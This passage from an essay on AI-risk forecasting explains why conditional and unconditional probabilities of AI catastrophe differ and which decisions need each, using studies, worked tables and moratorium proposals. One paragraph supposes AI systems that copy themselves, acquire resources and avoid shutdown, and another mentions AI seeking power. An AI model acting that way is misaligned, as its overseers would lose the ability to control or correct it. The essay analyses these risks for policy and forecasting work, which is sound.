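The groups disagree sharply, however, about the arrival of AI that meets higher thresholds. The sceptics' estimates of the chance of explosive growth by 2070 were all 11.2% or lower, while the concerned participants' were all at least 15%. Sceptics argued that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies adopt new technology slowly. Three of the 11 thought AI would probably never displace humans as the main force in the world.

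Even if transformative AI is defined as AI that causes explosive growth, the dispute doesn't seem to be mainly about whether it will arrive. If every catastrophe required explosive growth first, the risk given such growth would be 6% for the sceptics (0.12% divided by 2%) and 47% for the concerned group, which would reduce the gap between them from 170-fold to about eightfold. But the sceptics don't seem to think nearly all the danger comes after explosive growth. If they did, the growth question would have scored far higher on the study's measure of how much an answer would change someone's forecast. It scored only 0.02% of the maximum for the median sceptic.

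Rosenberg and colleagues list one disagreement about arrival, which is how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant area. They list three about danger: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Part of the remaining gap comes from the 2100 deadline. For a wider set of bad outcomes, including halving the population or making life miserable, the concerned group gave a 40% probability over the next thousand years and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group placed 35 of its 40 percentage points before 2100, while the sceptics placed most of theirs later.

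The study included 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common each kind of disagreement is. But a reader who saw only the estimates of 0.12% and 20% might easily have assumed, wrongly, that the sceptics thought powerful AI was unrealistic.

### Which news changes which number

A forecaster might put the chance that transformative AI is built at 60%, the chance of AI catastrophe if it is built at 20%, and the chance of AI catastrophe if it isn't at 1%. She might then hear that AI progress has sped up, that alignment research has gone well, or both.

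| News | Chance of arrival | Conditional figure | Unconditional figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 12.4% |
| Faster progress | 80% | 20% | 16.2% |
| Better alignment | 60% | 15% | 9.4% |
| Both | 80% | 15% | 12.2% |

Both pieces of news have changed her mind a lot about two important questions, but her total probability of catastrophe has barely moved. If she published only the total, she would appear to have learned nothing.

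People who forget the condition can also change a probability in response to news that doesn't affect it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes, assuming that HLMI will exist. AI has advanced very quickly since then, but a higher chance of HLMI is not in itself a reason to raise that figure, nor is evidence that current methods have stopped improving a reason to lower it. Faster progress would raise it only indirectly, for instance if AI is more dangerous when it arrives sooner.

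As with Ord's newer dates, a higher chance of arrival can't raise the total above the conditional figure. If the forecaster had already put arrival at 95%, raising it further could add only one percentage point to her total. If she then doubled her p(doom) after seeing an impressive new model, she must have become more pessimistic about what AI will do once it exists, and it would be fair to ask what in the model's behaviour convinced her.

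This may help explain why, in the disagreement study, near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did little to change either group's forecast. Both groups already expected powerful AI by 2100, so more evidence that it was coming gave them little reason to revise their forecasts. The concerned group found questions about alignment the most informative, while the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

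Some evidence affects both probabilities, and people can disagree about whether it should raise or lower them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, found by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant would have added 10 percentage points to a 35% forecast because powerful AI would be arriving sooner. Another would have worried a little less, because evaluations that can catch such behaviour are a good sign for safety. A third saw both effects and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out."

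Participants were similarly divided over explosive economic growth. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe by 2100, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four expected no net effect. Some argued that an economy growing that fast must have found a way to control very capable AI. Others took the growth as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Both can be right, because the first argument is a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe if transformative AI is built, while the second is a reason to raise the probability that it is built.

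Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the study said they did so because of the attention politicians and the public had paid to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Government attention could lead to a ban, which would lower the chance that transformative AI is built, or to safety rules, which would lower the risk if it is built. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can't show which of these the participants had in mind.

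### Which decision needs which number

A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know how likely patients are to die from it. If 40% of patients who have the operation die from it, and this patient has a 5% chance of having it, their chance of dying from it is 2%. The 2% is useless for the decision because it depends on how likely the patient is to choose the operation.

A developer deciding whether to build transformative AI also needs the conditional probability. Suppose a company thinks its project has a 25% chance of working and that the AI, if it works, has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. The unconditional probability is then 10%. If the company would accept at most a one in three risk, the 10% is within its limit but the 40% is not. The company should use the 40%, because the unconditional figure falls as the project becomes less likely to work, even if the AI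 would be just as dangerous once built.

The company needs the conditional figure even if it is only deciding whether to *try*, because failure would remove the benefits as well as the danger. A 25% chance of success multiplies both by a quarter, so it can't turn a bad gamble into a good one. Strictly, the company needs the causal version of the figure, which is the risk if it goes ahead in the world as it is.

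The one in three limit comes from an economics paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), which models the tradeoff between faster economic growth from AI and the chance that it kills everyone. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones finds that large gains can justify a one in three chance of extinction under *logarithmic utility*, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a *risk aversion coefficient* of 2 or more, extra consumption loses value much faster, and the acceptable risk in the models is far lower.

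A simplified example shows why. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, let a year of life at today's consumption be worth 6 units, and let death be worth 0. The value of a year is then:

Logarithmic: 6 + ln(c)

Risk aversion of 2: 6 + 1 − 1/c

The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/(value of a year if all goes well), the risk at which the gamble is worth 6 on average.

| Consumption if all goes well | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
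|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times today's | 43% | 14% |

In the last column, a year can never be worth more than 7, so no amount of wealth justifies a risk above one in seven. People who accept the same conditional figure can therefore still disagree about whether to build the AI. But under both formulas, the limit applies to the risk *if* they build it, so comparing it with an unconditional figure is a mistake.

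Bostrom reaches a much more permissive conclusion in the 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, comparing its development to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ageing and death, which superintelligence might cure. In the simplest model, which counts only the interests of people alive today, launching superintelligence would lengthen their lives on average even at a catastrophe risk of up to 97%. Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable, and the model leaves out how the gains are shared and the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom leaves an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk for its own sake to future work. Häggström, who at 58 is one of the people whose interests Bostrom's paper counts, writes in *full speed ahead* that arguing for faster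 AI development is abhorrent under present circumstances.

The 97% is also a limit on the conditional figure. Someone comparing it with a p(doom) of 10% would need to know whether the 10% allowed for a large chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence.

A company in a race must also consider that its rivals may build the AI anyway. Suppose the risk is 25% if the company goes ahead. If it stops, there is an 80% chance that a rival builds the AI with a 30% risk, which comes to 24%. Stopping would then reduce the risk by only one percentage point. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the race, believing that superintelligence would come with or without him. A government that could stop every company at once would instead be choosing between 25% and almost nothing, so it needs the probability of catastrophe if all companies stop, while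 a single company needs the probability if only it stops.

Someone deciding whether AI deserves more attention than other dangers needs the unconditional figure. Aird quotes Ord's estimates for both AI and nuclear war over the next century:

| | Chance it happens | Chance it ends human potential if it happens | Unconditional figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more intelligent than humanity | 50% | 20% | 10% |
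| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

AI is 100 times as great a risk as nuclear war by Ord's unconditional figures. It is only 10 times as great by his conditional ones, because they ignore how much less likely he thinks a full-scale nuclear war is than transformative AI. Comparing AI's conditional 20% with nuclear war's unconditional 0.1% makes AI look 200 times as great a risk. This mistake is easy to make, since surveys often give a conditional figure for AI, while estimates for other dangers usually allow for the chance that they never happen.

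Calculating expected deaths also requires the unconditional probability. Ord points out, in the summary by 80000_Hours, that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. If that 1% were conditional on transformative AI being built, and the chance of its being built were only 50%, the figure would be about 40 million.

A funder of alignment research needs both probabilities separately. The research helps only if someone builds transformative AI, so its value is the chance that this happens multiplied by how much the research lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does. The research also has to be ready in time. Ord thinks that the danger of being overtaken by AI might reduce the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but that the project could still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times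 as much good as a quicker one.

### If arrival is nearly certain

Some people think the distinction hardly matters now because transformative AI is almost inevitable. Forecasts from late 2026 give this view some support. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Even Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel also published in November.

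The table shows how far the unconditional figure falls below the conditional one, with a residual risk of 1%.

| Chance of arrival | Gap if the conditional figure is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 80% | 0.8 points | 3.8 points | 11.8 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 9.5 points | 29.5 points |

If transformative AI has a 95% chance of being built, a conditional risk of 20% becomes an unconditional risk of about 19%. Nobody can estimate the risk of AI catastrophe to within one percentage point, so a forecaster can reasonably use 20% for both. The gap is worth reporting if the chance is 80%, which is what the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives for AGI before 2100. At 50%, the unconditional figure is about half the conditional one.

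However, a forecaster who gives early dates doesn't always belong in the top row. Erdil's median of 2040 means a 50% chance by 2040, so Erdil belongs in the bottom row for any forecast with that deadline. The median also doesn't show how much of the other 50% is for transformative AI never being built.

A more basic problem is that whether transformative AI gets built is partly a choice. Forecasters who call it 95% likely are partly predicting that governments and companies won't stop it. An onlooker can reasonably make that prediction, but a government deciding whether to stop it can't take the 95% as given, just as the patient shouldn't decide to have the operation because a friend predicted it.

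In the summary of the July 2026 interview by 80000_Hours, Ord argues for a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a pause. After a pause, development resumes by default, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. The difference matters for the two figures because a pause mostly changes when superintelligence arrives, while a moratorium could also lower the chance that it ever does. Ord doesn't think strong incentives make it inevitable. He notes that scientists could probably clone people by now but don't, mostly because they don't want to. Cloning is an easier case, since no company or army expected to gain much from it. But Ord also expects the dangers of AI to become more obvious as systems improve, which would give leaders a selfish reason to agree to a moratorium.

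Ord doesn't think checking compliance is hopeless. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half on the runway so that the other side's spy planes could see that they had been destroyed. He suggests that countries could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It would also monitor runs above 10^22 and require groups of more than 16 top-end chips to be kept in facilities that inspectors can watch. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

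They also estimate what smaller efforts would achieve. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So "it's coming anyway" may be nearly true if only one company or even one country stops, but false if a large enough coalition does.

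Politicians and campaigners are trying to limit AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which could delay arrival. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would probably do more to reduce the danger from AI that companies have already built. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers to block work on the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal.

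Judging a moratorium requires both the total probability of catastrophe and the probability conditional on transformative AI being built, even if AI is otherwise nearly certain to arrive. If the chance of arrival is 95%, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% with transformative AI and 1% without it, the total risk is about 19%. A moratorium with a 30% chance of holding for good would lower the chance of arrival to 66.5% and the total risk to 13.6%, but the conditional risk would still be 20%. Anyone who had been using 20% as "the risk from AI" because the two numbers were nearly equal would conclude that the moratorium achieved nothing.

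A moratorium that fails could also make AI more dangerous. Ord worries that many developers might gather just below the permitted limit, ready to race when the moratorium ends. In this example, the moratorium would still reduce the total probability of catastrophe unless it raised the conditional probability from 20% to more than 28%.
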